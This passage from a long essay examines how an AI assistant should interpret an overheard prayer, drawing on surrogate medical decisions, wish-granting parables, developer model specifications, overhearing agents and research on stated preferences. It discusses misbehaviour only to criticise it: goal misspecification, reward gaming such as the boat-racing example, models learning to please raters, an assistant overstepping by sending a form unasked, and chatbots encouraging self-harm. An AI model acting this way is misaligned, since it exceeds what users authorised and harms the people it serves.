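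Saying the right words may not be enough. Stonestreet and colleagues describe a scene from the documentary *Extremis* in which a doctor assures the daughter of a dying woman named Selena that the whole team is hoping for a miracle, and the daughter doesn't respond. Selena's family kept her on the breathing machine. She regained consciousness at times and died six months later, and Stonestreet thinks it is open to interpretation whether that was a bad outcome. He believes doctors who stay neutral are often protecting themselves from the family's pain. His evidence is mostly his own experience as a chaplain, but it is a useful warning against treating the protocol as a script. He also disliked a colleague's solution of wording her prayers so that families wrongly thought she was praying for a miracle.

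Praying for a miracle does not reliably mean wanting every possible treatment, though the 2009 paper *Religious coping and use of intensive life-prolonging care near death* is sometimes read as showing that it does. Phelps, Maciejewski and colleagues used a questionnaire to measure how much 345 US patients with advanced cancer relied on religion to cope, then followed them until death, a median of 122 days later. In their last week of life, 13.6% of the patients with high scores received mechanical ventilation or resuscitation, against 4.2% of those with low scores. After adjustment for age and race, the odds were 2.9 times as high (95% confidence interval 1.14 to 7.35). The uncertainty is large because only about 24 high-scoring patients and 7 low-scoring patients received these treatments.

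The questionnaire measured a style of coping and did not record what anyone prayed for. The outcome was the treatment patients received, which a relative or doctor may have chosen for them. Phelps and colleagues adjusted for whether patients had said they wanted heroic measures, and the odds ratio stayed at 2.9. If religious coping were just another way of stating that preference, the adjustment should have reduced the odds ratio.

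Brothers (2009), in *Coping with Religious Coping*, offers an indirect explanation. People who turn to God when they are ill are more likely to believe in God, and believers may be more likely to hold moral views that lead them to ask for intensive treatment, which doctors are reluctant to refuse. On this account, patients ask the doctor for treatment, separately from anything they say to God. Their congregations may also influence them. HealthDay's *Hospice Use Down in Terminal Patients With Religious Support* reports that, in a study of 343 patients with advanced cancer, those with strong support from religious communities were less likely to enter hospice care. Still, more than 86% of the high scorers in the Phelps study did not receive intensive care in their last week, so a doctor has to ask a praying patient directly whether they would accept a ventilator.

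### Predicting what a patient would choose

Once the patient can't answer, a statistical rule may do as well as a relative. Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007), in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, tried a crude one that ignored who the patient was. It predicted that a patient would want life-saving treatment if there was at least a 1% chance of ending up able to reason, remember and communicate, and would otherwise refuse it. On scenarios from the earlier studies it was right 78.5% of the time, and surrogates were right 78.4% of the time. (The surrogates probably beat their usual 68% because these scenarios were easier.)

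In 2014, the bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler turned the idea into a formal proposal called the patient preference predictor. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* explains that they wanted to survey many people about hypothetical treatments and use traits such as age, religion and education to estimate what an incapacitated patient would choose. *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* restates the main objection, which is that the decision should reflect the patient's own values and not those of people who share her traits. Even if 90% of people like her would refuse antibiotics, she may be among the 10% who would not.

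The personalised version, the P4, is meant to meet this objection. It would be a large language model trained further on the patient's own emails, interviews, health records or other data. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) defend it against its published critics in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*. The group includes several of the people who proposed the P4, as well as Rid and Wendler. They concede that no one has yet finished and formally tested a detailed prototype of their design.

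Simpler systems have been tested. The Technical University of Munich's *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) describes the first predictor built with machine learning, which used survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland. The researchers trained one model on demographic data, another on the kind of data found in health records, and a third on more detailed information about personal preferences. All three predicted whether someone would want resuscitation after a cardiac arrest better than the participants' partners did, with accuracy of up to 70.6%. That is a respectable result on a single question, but even at the highest accuracy, the prediction was wrong for almost three people in ten.

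*Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (Sim, Quek and colleagues, 2025) reports 86.7% agreement between 15 people and the AI agents they trained to act as their proxies in care planning. The participants were in a workshop and could correct the agent as they went, so the figure can't be compared directly with a surrogate's guess about someone in a coma. Earp and colleagues also cite a system built from interviews that predicted people's attitudes and preferences with about 85% accuracy, close to how consistently people repeat their own answers two weeks later. It is an open question whether that would hold for medical choices.

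Critics doubt that such models are reliable for individual patients. Georg Starke and Ralf Jox, who later worked on the Swiss predictor themselves, warned that a personalised model might fall back on the most common view in its original training data when the patient's view was unusual. Earp and colleagues reply that this depends on how engineers train the model, and that someone would have to build one to find out. Starke and Jox also objected that a model wouldn't understand a patient's reasons. Earp and colleagues answer that it helps to know whether a patient would want treatment even if nobody knows why, and that the model could at least point relatives to evidence, such as an old email in which the patient said he would never want to live unable to speak to his family.

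A deeper problem is that nobody can check whether the prediction was right. A patient who dies can't confirm it, and one who recovers may have been changed by the illness. Earp and colleagues accept this, but point out that it applies equally to human surrogates, so the fair test is to compare the predictor with surrogates on hypothetical cases. That seems right, but such a test doesn't show that either can tell what people want once they are actually ill.

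The records may also mislead. *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025) notes that medical records often under-document marginalised patients' preferences. Black and Hispanic patients in the United States are less likely than white patients to have do-not-resuscitate orders, partly because of cultural differences and historical mistrust. A model could easily learn that mistrust as a preference for resuscitation.

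Even if a predictor were clearly more accurate than families, it wouldn't follow that it should decide, because people may care who decides for them as well as what the decision is. Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler raised this question in 2007 and left it open. Surveys since then suggest that most patients put accuracy ahead of sparing their families stress, which supports using a predictor. Earp and colleagues, however, want it to advise surrogates and not to work alone. Some critics would demand more accuracy from a tool that overrules a relative than from one that helps her. The debate remains theoretical. *Patient preference predictors revisited* found that no hospital had adopted a predictor in the 18 years since the first proposal.

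Two of the P4's critics, Angela Ballantyne and Rochelle Style, made the most promising suggestion. They would have the model draft an advance directive while the person is still well, so that she can correct and approve it. She can fix a wrong guess in a few minutes, and the doctors will eventually read her own decision.

### What an assistant can borrow

An assistant that sent Ines's application because it heard her pray would deserve Sir William James's complaint about officious kindness. It could instead treat what it overhears as trustees treat a letter of wishes, as guidance on how to use powers it already has. For example, if she told it to clear out her drafts, it could take her prayer into account when deciding what to delete.

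Substituted judgement is a poor model for the assistant, however. Surrogates guess because the patient can't answer and the decision can't wait, but the assistant can wait and ask Ines at breakfast. Surrogates are right about 70% of the time at best, but that wouldn't justify the assistant guessing when it could have asked her.

Courts also have formalities that an assistant lacks. An English will must normally be in writing, and the testator must sign it in front of two witnesses, so she knows when her words start to count. When judges stopped treating "I hope" as a command, solicitors could change how they drafted wills. Ines has no such warning in her kitchen, where she may use the same tone to complain about the form and to tell the assistant to send it.

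The nephew who expected a house can sue, and a family that disagrees with a hospital can often get a second opinion or go to court before anyone turns off the ventilator. No one holds a hearing before an assistant sends something for a user. Its developers can provide rough substitutes by having the assistant show Ines the finished application, wait for a clear yes, and keep a record of what it did and why. But if she later disputes that record, she will probably have to take it up with the company that built the assistant.

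## Literal wording, intended meaning and today's assistants

A court can take months to decide what someone meant by "I hope" in a will, but an assistant has a second or two to work out what Ines means each time she says something to it.

### One request, three readings

Suppose Ines tells the assistant, "Remind me on Friday night to send the Lisbon form." The literal content of a request is what its words mean under the ordinary rules of the language, and a reminder at 11:59 p.m. on Friday would satisfy hers. The intended meaning is what the speaker is trying to communicate. Ines means a reminder early enough in the evening for her to finish the form. The underlying purpose is her reason for wanting the reminder, which is to submit her application before the employer's deadline.

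Some requests are hardly ever meant literally. "Can you open the form?" is literally a question about what the assistant can do, and "yes" would be a true but irritating answer. Cases are harder when a request is clear but won't achieve its purpose. Suppose the job advertisement says that applications close at noon on Friday. A reminder at seven that evening would fit Ines's words and her meaning, but it would come too late to be useful. The assistant should tell her about the deadline at once, because she would plainly want to know even though she didn't ask.

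The assistant could serve Ines's purpose even more reliably by finishing the form itself and sending it on Thursday. But she asked for a reminder, and people who ask for a reminder usually intend to do the thing themselves. Her purpose helps the assistant interpret the request and notice when it is going to fail, but it doesn't expand what she has allowed the assistant to do. One purpose also usually has another behind it. Ines wants to send the form to get the job, and she may want the job to get away from her manager. An assistant that followed this chain far enough could decide to write her resignation letter.

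### The monkey's paw and the burning house

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), worried about machines that would act only on the literal content of a request. In *God & Golem, Inc.* (1964) he retold "The Monkey's Paw", a horror story by W. W. Jacobs. An elderly couple acquire a dried paw that grants three wishes, and the husband wishes for £200. The next day a man from their son's employer tells them that the factory machinery has killed their son. The firm admits no liability but offers them £200. At his wife's urging, the husband wishes their son alive again. When something knocks at the door in the night, he uses the last wish to send it away.

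Wiener wrote that magic "grants what you ask for, not what you should have asked for". He expected automatic machines to follow instructions just as literally, especially machines that learn. If you set one to win a war game, it will pursue victory as you defined it, even if that means losing everyone on your own side, unless your definition includes their survival. In a 1960 article in *Science*, he had already pointed out that people may be unable to step in once a fast machine has started, so they should be quite sure that the purpose they put into it is the one they really want.

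Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write at length about the dangers of advanced AI, tried to show how hard it is to be sure. His essay "The Hidden Complexity of Wishes" (2007) asks you to imagine that your mother is trapped in a burning building and that you own an Outcome Pump, a small time machine that resets time until a condition you specify comes true. It has no mind and doesn't understand English, so you have to define the condition in terms its sensors can measure. You hold up a photograph of your mother and ask for her to get as far as possible from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and throws her body high into the air, quickly increasing her distance from the centre, as you specified.

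You could add to the wish that she must be alive, but she might then survive in a coma. The device in the essay also has a "Regret Button" and is built to avoid futures in which the user presses it, but it meets that condition if a burning beam flattens you before you can reach the button. Yudkowsky explains that the wish seems simple only because people who think "get her out of there" have already discarded, without noticing, all the ways of getting her out that they would never accept. He concludes that a genie is safe only if it judges outcomes by all the same standards as you do, in which case you could just ask it to do whatever you ought to wish for.

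The paw in Jacobs's story seems spiteful and the Outcome Pump has no feelings, but their results are about equally bad. Contracts leave similar gaps, as Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield showed with their order for peas, but people can rely on custom and the courts to fill them. Believers can pray vaguely, or for the wrong thing, because they trust God to know what they should have asked for. A machine that granted their prayers would give them no such protection.

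### Understanding a wish and acting on it

People who use today's chatbots rarely encounter this kind of literalness. If you ask one how to get your mother out of a burning house, it tells you to call the fire service. Language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, and they pick up from it most of the unspoken conditions that the Outcome Pump lacked.

Some people had always thought the danger was exaggerated, for roughly this reason. The researcher Richard Loosemore argued that a machine confused enough to take "maximize human pleasure" to mean putting everyone on a dopamine drip would never become powerful, because it would be just as confused about everything else.

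The usual reply, which is older than chatbots, is that a powerful system would understand us, and might even know what its makers meant better than they did, but would still pursue the goal they actually gave it. What they would have preferred would affect its choices only if that goal made their preferences matter. Soares's example of contraception illustrates the same point. The makers also couldn't fix the mistake by telling the finished system to adopt the goal they had meant to give it, because a system that didn't already care about their intentions would have no reason to obey.

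Part of that reply was about timing. Its defenders assumed that the makers would have to fix the goal while the system was still too crude to understand an instruction like "do what I mean". By the time it could understand, it would already be pursuing that goal. Language models have weakened this part of the argument. Developers first train a model to predict text, which teaches it a great deal about what people mean, and only later train it to behave as an assistant. By then it already has a good idea of what "be helpful" means. Developers still can't be certain that it has learned to act on that idea. It may have learned something that looked the same in training, such as pleasing whoever rates its answers.

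In 2023 the AI researcher Matthew Barnett started a long argument about this on LessWrong, the web forum that had hosted much of the earlier debate. He observed that GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, could tell good outcomes from bad ones about as well as an ordinary person when asked. Developers therefore had something close to a usable specification of what people value, and they could question and check it. Barnett thought that Yudkowsky and his colleagues had treated getting such a specification as a large part of the problem, and that they should now admit it was easier than they had expected.

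Yudkowsky and others answered that they had never doubted that a clever machine would understand human values, and that the hard part was making those values the machine's goals. Yudkowsky later added a note to the old essay saying that the Outcome Pump isn't an AI and that he had meant to show how much information it takes to describe what people want. Barnett replied that he was talking about the specification and had not claimed to have solved the problem of motivation. Another objection is that a model's judgements may be good enough for ordinary cases and still fail if a powerful system searches for whatever outcome the model rates highest, much as OpenAI's boat-racing system exploited the game's points system.

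Barnett's point matters in practice because an assistant that didn't understand Ines would be useless to her, whatever its goals. But her safety also depends on whether the assistant acts on what it understands, which is the distinction his critics draw. An assistant could explain very well why a prayer to God is not a request to a machine and then send the form anyway, because its training had rewarded finished tasks more than restraint. Tests of behaviour can't always distinguish a failure to understand from a failure to act on that understanding. When the best agent in Ning and colleagues' phone benchmark didn't ask a question it needed to ask, it may not have noticed that information was missing, or it may have noticed and carried on.

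### What developers tell their models

Developers now write in ordinary English how they want a model to read requests, and use these texts in training. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as the company's formal framework for how its models behave. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a document it calls a constitution in January 2026. The Spec consists largely of rules, ranked to determine which takes priority in a conflict. More of the constitution is devoted to reasons, and in it Anthropic asks the model to use its judgement.

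The constitution and the Spec both reject literalism, and both caution against reading too much into a request. Under the constitution, Claude should read instructions neither too literally nor too liberally, and attend to the goals behind them and to standards the person hasn't mentioned. The Spec's section on respecting the letter and spirit of instructions tells the model to follow what a user explicitly says and to deal sensibly with what she implies, without overstepping. In the reminder example, an assistant following either document would mention the noon deadline.

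OpenAI and Anthropic restrain their models in different ways. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025 version) explains that broad goals such as empowering users and preventing harm can't settle what to do when they conflict. It therefore sets out a "chain of command", under which the model obeys users and developers (the businesses that build products on it) unless an instruction falls into certain categories that call for a refusal or a safer answer. The model also must not adopt goals beyond those its instructions give it. Anthropic compares Claude to a conscientious professional who stays within the scope of what people have asked and authorised her to do, and who tells them when she thinks they are making a mistake.

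The Spec advises an assistant to weigh the harm of a wrong guess against the bother of a question. thezvi's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists the rule about stating assumptions and asking clarifying questions among the "guidelines", the Spec's weakest rules, which a user can override if the context makes clear that she wants something else. On this question, Anthropic's constitution is mostly concerned with long tasks, where an agent that stops to wait for an answer can waste hours. It suggests that Claude find ways to ask while it keeps working, or make its choices easy to see and undo, and says that the best time to pause is just before a destructive step. Sending a job application destroys nothing, but Ines can't easily take it back, so the same reasoning applies.

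The companies differ most over wellbeing. When it released the February 2025 version of the Spec, OpenAI said its models should work to understand a user's goals and give critical feedback where appropriate, but should not steer her with an agenda. The October 2025 version added a section discouraging responses that could isolate users or make them emotionally reliant on the model. Anthropic goes further and asks Claude to care about people's long-term wellbeing. Its constitution also tells Claude to respect people's right to make decisions within their own purview, and to lean towards their autonomy even when someone wants help with something legal that endangers only herself. Those instructions weigh against sending Ines's form, although a bold reader could argue that caring about her long-term wellbeing is a reason to send it, because she might be glad of it in a year.

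The rules that both companies have written about authority don't cover an overheard prayer. Under both, the model should treat instructions inside an email or a web page as information, not orders, so an assistant that reads a message with the words "forward this to everyone you know" isn't bound to obey it. These rules depend on where an instruction comes from. Ines's prayer comes from the right person, in her own voice, so the assistant has to notice that she is talking to somebody else.

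The documents also give little guidance on religion. Christian reports in *AI models overlook religion but also favor some faiths including Catholicism* that scholars who examined OpenAI's and Anthropic's key alignment documents found "almost no mentions of religion". They recommended that developers adopt explicit policies they can defend. Axios' *AI stumbles on questions of faith* (2026) describes research by a group from four American universities. The group asked 1,125 US adults whether they would expect religion to come up in answers to ethical and personal questions, and tested 27 language models on 150 questions about topics such as grief, marriage and addiction. The researchers want models to recognise when religious resources are relevant without assuming that the user wants them. That advice is also sensible for an assistant that has heard Ines pray, which shouldn't take her prayer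 as a reason to start adding Bible verses to her calendar.

### People who pray with a machine

People already make many religious requests of these systems. In October 2026 OpenAI published an analysis of those that ChatGPT received between September 2025 and September 2026. According to Christianity Daily, there were about 70 million a week, of which 45% concerned Islam and 34% Christianity. About 22 million a week were about studying and interpreting religious texts, and 16 million were about customs and holidays. Relevant (2026) reports another 16 million about beliefs, meaning and spiritual guidance. *In God We Trust, In AI We Ask* (Zheng et al., 2026) reports 900 million weekly users in early 2026, which works out to roughly one religious request a week for every thirteen users.

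Christian Today's *Half of Christian questions on ChatGPT are attempts to understand the Bible* quotes OpenAI's summary that people use AI to deepen their understanding of their faith, not to replace it. The topics fit that description, but a count of topics can't show how the answers affected anyone's faith. These news reports also don't list prayer as a category.

Ipsos polled 1,011 US adults in August 2026 for NPR's *A surprising number of Americans use AI for spiritual reasons* (2026), and 61% had used an AI tool. Of those users, 13% had generated prayers with one, or about 8% of all the adults polled. Among users, 11% had sought spiritual guidance from AI, and nearly seven in ten said they never would.

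A person who asks an AI to write a prayer is asking it for words. If Ines says "Write me a prayer about the Lisbon job", the assistant should write one. The petition in the prayer is addressed to God, even though the assistant composed it. Amy Wight, a Virginian who has practised witchcraft for 30 years, told NPR that she sometimes gets ideas for prayers from AI but writes the final versions herself.

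Others pray with the help of an app. In South Korea, a service called Chowon answers Christians' worries with Bible verses chosen for them and interpretations written by AI. Researchers have studied this practice most closely. In *Value-Sensitive AI for Prayer*, Kwon, Yoo and colleagues (2026) asked eight Korean Christians in their twenties, all of whom prayed at least five times a week, to keep a prayer diary for two weeks. The participants recorded what they prayed about, whom they addressed, how they felt, and what an imaginary magical tool might do to improve the experience.

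They often asked God for things, but they said that having their wishes granted was not the main aim, and that the relief of telling their troubles to someone powerful satisfied them most. One said this would be true even if her prayer were only "an echo to the void without an answer". Some made pacts with God to give up a habit, and found these more binding than ordinary resolutions. One man had tried getting ChatGPT to write his prayers but disliked it because it described his whole situation for him and left him nothing to think through. He preferred a Bible app that asked him questions.

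This counts against the idea that an assistant helps people by bringing about what they pray for, because they would still lack most of what these eight people valued in prayer. But the group was small, young and devout, and they were describing ordinary days. The mother of a sick child would probably care much more about whether her prayer was granted.

Kwon and colleagues then drew up four imaginary systems and showed them to 21 Korean Christians, five of whom had also taken part in the earlier study.

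| Imaginary system | What it would do | Willing to use it, out of 21 |
|---|---|---|
| Daily Thankful | Search the user's messages, photos and posts for things to thank God for | 14 |
| Prayer of the Past | Print an old entry from the user's prayer journal at seemingly random moments | 13 |
| Prayer of the Other | Show strangers' prayers on similar subjects, without names | 12 |
| Question for Your Prayer | Ask probing questions about a prayer the user has typed in | 9 |

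With so few people, the differences mean little, but strikingly, the system that would read their private messages did best and the one that would talk to them did worst. One participant said the religious purpose made the monitoring feel less intrusive. Another, commenting on the talking system, said that using AI might turn prayer into a conversation with a partner "that is not God". Several objected to Daily Thankful because it would look for things to be grateful for on their behalf, and they thought doing this themselves was the point of a prayer of thanks.

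Prayer of the Past raises a more serious problem. The printed page is supposed to seem random, but the software would choose an entry to suit the user's current worries. The diarists had described finding answers to their prayers in chance remarks and in lines from books. Kwon and colleagues see the system's obscurity as an advantage because it leaves people free to find their own meaning in the page. But a believer could also take the page for an answer from God, not knowing that a program had read her journal and picked it. Secretly sending Ines's form raises the same problem on a larger scale.

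Some people talk to a chatbot as if it were a holy figure. Zheng et al. write that millions of people now use chatbots framed as spiritual guides or even deities, and that some confess moral failings to them. Text With Jesus, an app launched in 2023, answers in the voice of Jesus and charges for conversations with some other biblical characters. In 2024, a Catholic chapel in Lucerne, Switzerland, put an animated AI Jesus in its confessional as an art project and warned visitors not to tell it anything personal. These characters can also be unreliable about religion. TechRadar's *Why some people are treating ChatGPT like a God* mentions a Catholic "priest GPT" that said it was fine to baptise babies in Gatorade.

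When someone types a prayer into an app, whether the app may carry it out as a request depends on what the person believes. Someone who knows that Text With Jesus is a program, and types "please help me write to my brother", has asked the program for help with a letter. Someone who believes that Jesus is answering through the app, and begs him for a job in Lisbon, is addressing Jesus. If the app applied for the job, it would be acting in her name without her permission. If the company had charged her for an app that sounds like Jesus, it would also have helped to cause her mistaken belief.

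The people most likely to make that mistake may also be the most vulnerable. A June 2026 article in Asia Times reports numerous cases in which chatbots, after long, consuming conversations, condoned or encouraged users' plans to harm themselves or others, though there are no official figures. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in October 2026 that he was "very uncomfortable" with people giving AI models religious force or surrendering their judgement to them. Relevant's *Sam Altman Is 'Very Uncomfortable' With People Treating AI Like a Religion* (2026) reports that he called it a real safety issue.

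### Messages that ask for nothing

OpenAI's economists sort what people type into ChatGPT into "asking", "doing" and "expressing", and the company's *Signals individual data* (2026) defines these terms. A user who is "asking" wants information or clarification, and one who is "doing" wants ChatGPT to produce something or carry out a task. A user who is "expressing" shares views or feelings without seeking information or action.

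"What do Catholics say before a journey?" counts as asking, and "Write me a prayer for my interview" counts as doing. If Ines types "Lord, get me out of this office" to ChatGPT, her message is grammatically a command, but it counts as expressing because she wants nothing from ChatGPT. The classes depend on what the user wants from the machine, so a program that only looked for imperative verbs would misclassify her message as doing.

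Messages that ask for nothing are common. According to 2025 figures reported by The Independent, just over half of ChatGPT messages were classed as asking, 35% as doing and around 14% as expressing, a share that had grown considerably over the previous year. ChatGPT was receiving about 18 billion messages a week by July 2025, so roughly 2.5 billion a week asked for nothing. Only a small fraction of those can have been prayers, but an assistant that treated every message as a task would misread about one in seven, even among people who had chosen to write to it.

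### Software that overhears

Ines had not chosen to address the assistant when she prayed. Most voice assistants are supposed to ignore speech like hers, because they wait for a wake word such as "Alexa" before they record or act on anything, but they sometimes wake up by mistake. In *When Speakers Are All Ears*, Dubois, Kolcun and colleagues (2020) played 134 hours of television programmes to popular smart speakers twice and found up to 0.95 false activations an hour. *Unacceptable, Where Is My Privacy?* (2020) reports more than a thousand sounds that could set off an assistant by accident, including the word "unacceptable", which woke Alexa.

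In 2018, a Portland, Oregon, couple's Amazon Echo recorded their private conversation and sent it to one of the husband's employees. Amazon explained that the speaker had activated at a word that sounded like "Alexa" and then mistaken something in the conversation for "send message". It asked aloud who the message was for, matched more of the background talk to a name in the contact list, asked for confirmation, and detected the word "right". On this account the device checked before it acted, as a careful assistant should, but the check was useless because the couple didn't know it was asking them a question.

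Engineers have therefore tried to teach devices to recognise when someone is talking to them. In *Device-Directed Utterance Detection*, Mallidi, Maas and colleagues (2018) built a classifier for Amazon that combined the sound of an utterance with its transcript and signals from the speech recogniser. They measured its equal error rate, the error rate at the setting where a system wrongly accepts background speech as often as it wrongly rejects speech meant for it. The rate was 20.1% with the transcript alone, 10.9% with the sound alone and 5.2% with everything together, so how people spoke was a better clue to whom they were addressing than the words they used. Newer systems probably do better, but at 5.2% a device would take about five of every hundred remarks between other people as meant for it, and someone praying alone in a kitchen may sound a lot like someone talking to a smart speaker.

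Proactive agents do not wait to be addressed. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Proactive Agent*, trained models to monitor events on a user's computer, such as typing, copying text and opening web pages, and to offer help when they predicted that the user needed it and would accept. The best model missed none of the occasions when help was wanted, but about half of its offers were false alarms, as scored by another model trained to imitate people's judgements of which offers were welcome. A false alarm did little harm in this design because the user could turn the offer down.

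In *Overhearing LLM Agents*, Zhu and Callison-Burch (2025) named the listening version an "overhearing agent". It follows a conversation without taking part and helps in the background. Such an agent might prepare materials while teachers discuss a lesson, or schedule a meeting while colleagues are still comparing their calendars. In an earlier study with Osgood, they had audio models listen to games of Dungeons & Dragons and assist the player who runs the game. Some of the models could pick up on hints in the conversation without anyone giving them an order.

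For an agent of this kind, Ines's prayer would be an almost perfect cue. She names a goal, says she wants it badly, and has a draft of the form that seems to be holding her up. If the agent puts a note on her screen about the unfinished form, a false alarm would annoy her for a moment and perhaps make her uncomfortable that it was listening. The agent in the calendar example is less cautious, because it acts while the people concerned are still talking. An agent that treated the Lisbon form in the same way would have sent it while Ines was still praying.

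## What stated preferences can show

When Ines prays for the job in Lisbon, her words are the assistant's only evidence that she wants it. Economists have long wondered how reliable such statements are. In 1972 Peter Bohm published an influential comparison of what people said they would pay with what they actually paid, and more than a hundred similar studies have followed.

### Asking about things nobody buys

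Governments and courts often need to value something that has no price. Crane (2018) recounts in *In surveys, people say they'll pay twice what they're actually willing to* that after the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled oil off Alaska in 1989, lawyers had to work out what it was worth to clean up the coast and protect the animals. A woman in Ohio may care about the Alaskan coast without ever doing anything that would show it, so someone has to ask her what protecting it is worth to her.

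The most direct method is contingent valuation. Researchers describe a change in a survey, such as a fleet of escort ships to prevent another spill, and ask people what they would pay for it. Some surveys let people name any sum, while others give a sum and ask for a yes or no, like a referendum on a tax. Lewis, Richardson and Schuhmann (2025) explain that economists expect honest answers to the yes-or-no question if everyone would have to pay and people believe the result will count. Someone who said yes to a $50 tax she thought too high might end up paying it. But an honest yes shows only that a person would pay at least $50, so researchers ask different people about different sums and use the answers to estimate how much people would pay.

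In a choice experiment, people pick between options that differ in several ways at once, usually including the price. A researcher might show Ines a dozen pairs of jobs with different cities and salaries. Suppose her answers fit a utility function of the form

u = a × (1 if the job is in Lisbon, otherwise 0) + b × (salary in thousands of euros).

Being in Lisbon is then worth a/b thousand euros a year to her. If a is 1.2 and b is 0.2, she would take a job there for up to €6,000 less. Xhakollari, Asioli and Nayga, in *Mitigating hypothetical bias in choice Experiments*, cite a count of 727 articles using the method in applied economics journals in 2020.

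Even when people do make choices, those choices may reveal little about what a researcher cares about. Dangerous jobs pay more, so in principle the extra pay shows how much workers value a longer life. Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, object that such jobs differ from safe ones in many other ways, and that the people who take them aren't typical. The researchers instead varied details such as income and age at death in 28 short life stories, and asked about 3,000 Americans which of two lives they would prefer for themselves.

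When two people saw the same pair, their answers had a correlation of 0.22, meaning they agreed about 61% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 predicted a person's choice better than another person's choice did. The researchers estimate that it picked the majority's favourite in 86% to 92% of pairs. They don't claim that it can recover a particular individual's preferences, which an assistant working for Ines would need to know.

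### How far words run ahead of money

Hypothetical bias is the gap between what people say they would pay and what they actually pay. Researchers usually measure it as the ratio of the stated amount to the amount paid. If a woman says she would give $30 to a wildlife fund and then gives $10, her ratio is 3.

In 2001 the economists John List and Craig Gallet pooled 29 studies and found that people overstated their preferences by a factor of about three. Murphy, Allen and colleagues, in *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation* (2005), found a similar mean of 2.60 in 83 comparisons from 28 studies, but a median of only 1.35. A few very high ratios, the largest above 25, pulled up the mean. In a 2003 draft of the same paper, Murphy and colleagues also rechecked List and Gallet's data and found 16 apparent coding errors. Two of the most extreme ratios came from a single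 study that used different methods for the hypothetical question and the real payments. So although people overstated their preferences about threefold on average, that figure is a poor guide to any one answer.

The gap between what people said they would pay and what they actually paid grew with the sum they named. In the simplest model that Murphy and colleagues fitted, someone who said $7.18 would pay about $3.89, or 54% of it, and someone who said $26.55 would pay about $10.24, or 39%.

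*Understanding Hypothetical Bias* (Penn and Hu, 2018) drew on 131 studies. According to Crane, people in these studies said they would spend almost twice what they actually spent. Hu warned that the true gap might be even larger, because the "real" spending also took place in experiments, where people sometimes knew that someone was watching.

Crane reports how well three remedies worked. "Cheap talk", which means warning people beforehand that respondents tend to exaggerate and asking them not to, reduced the gap by 41%. Telling people that their honest answers mattered reduced it by 95%. Asking people afterwards how sure they were, so that researchers could discount the doubtful answers, reduced it by 99%, but Penn and Hu (2023), in *Adjusting and Calibrating Elicited Values Based on Follow-up Certainty Questions*, found that this method can overcorrect.

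The evidence on cheap talk is mixed. Xhakollari and colleagues examined twelve choice experiments that tested it. Three found that it worked, and four had mixed results. But Penn and Hu (2019), in *Cheap talk efficacy under potential and actual Hypothetical Bias*, found that it works better when people exaggerate more, so some of the failures may come from studies in which people weren't exaggerating much.

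People seem to exaggerate less when stating the price they would accept for something than the price they would pay. *The Extent of Hypothetical Bias in Willingness to Accept* (Penn and Hu, 2021) found no significant difference between hypothetical and real sums in a field experiment with containers of honey.

### Why people's words miss what they want

At least four things can separate what people say from what they want, and they affect prayers to different degrees.

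**People can ask for things without giving anything up.** Ines can pray for Lisbon, a kinder manager and a new hip for her mother without having to rank them. Her prayer is decent evidence that she would like the job, but poor evidence that she would give up her flat and her friends for it. Still, someone who expects an answer to her prayer has some reason to be careful what she asks for. Survey answers improved when researchers persuaded people that their answers mattered, and many people who pray already believe that their prayers matter. In *What we think prayers do*, Thunström and Noy (2022) asked Christians who welcomed a stranger's prayer how likely God was to answer it, and the average reply was 78%.

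**The speaker wants to look good.** Pope (2024), in *Religious Worship Attendance in America*, used location data from about 2.1 million phones to measure how often Americans went to worship over 47 weeks before the pandemic. He counted visits to a place of worship on that religion's main day, such as Sunday for most churches, and generously treated anyone who went in at least 36 of the weeks as a weekly attender. By this measure, 5% of people attended weekly, while 22% claimed to in a Pew Research survey. For monthly attendance, the figures were 21% and 30%.

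Phone data miss some worshippers, because Orthodox Jews don't use phones on the Sabbath and some congregations meet in schools or rented rooms. In a separate survey, 87% of people said they always or almost always take their phone to services, though this is also self-reported. When Pope counted visits on any day of the week, the weekly share rose to 9%, which he considers too high because it includes people who come for things like preschool. The researcher Lyman Stone raised objections to the phone data, and Pope replied in *Response from Devin Pope, on religious attendance* (2024). Cruder methods also suggest that people overstate their attendance. Religion News Service's *How many Mormons are actually in church every week in the US* (2024) describes a study from the 1990s in which researchers used churches' attendance figures and counted cars in parking lots. They concluded that about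 half of the Christians who called themselves weekly attenders probably weren't.

Vanity may not explain all of this, since people also misremember. The wording of the question matters too. In a government survey that asks people what they did the day before, 19% of Americans report attending worship on a typical Sunday, while Pope's phone data show about 14% attending in a typical week. That gap is much smaller than the one for weekly attendance. Perhaps people who answer "every week" to a question about their habits are describing how often they mean to go.

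Ines prays alone, to a God who she believes already knows whether she means it, so she has little reason to pretend. If she said the same prayer at her mother's table, the assistant should give it less weight. Even alone, she might pray for what she thinks she ought to want. And if she learns that the assistant is listening, she may change how she prays because she has an audience.

**The speaker can't put what they want into words.** The traveller who ordered the cheapest flight, for instance, never mentioned the layover. Researchers can partly avoid this problem by showing people options to choose from. The people who read the life stories, for example, didn't have to say what a year of life was worth. Murphy and colleagues found less exaggeration in surveys that offered choices than in those that asked for a figure, possibly because seeing the alternatives makes people think harder about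 them.

When Ines says "Lisbon", she may mean a life with more sun and less contact with her manager. Paul gives the Christian answer to this difficulty in his letter to the Romans, where he admits that we don't know what to pray for and says that the Spirit pleads for us without words. An assistant doesn't have the Spirit's insight, but if Ines wants to talk about the job, it can show her two real vacancies and ask which she prefers.

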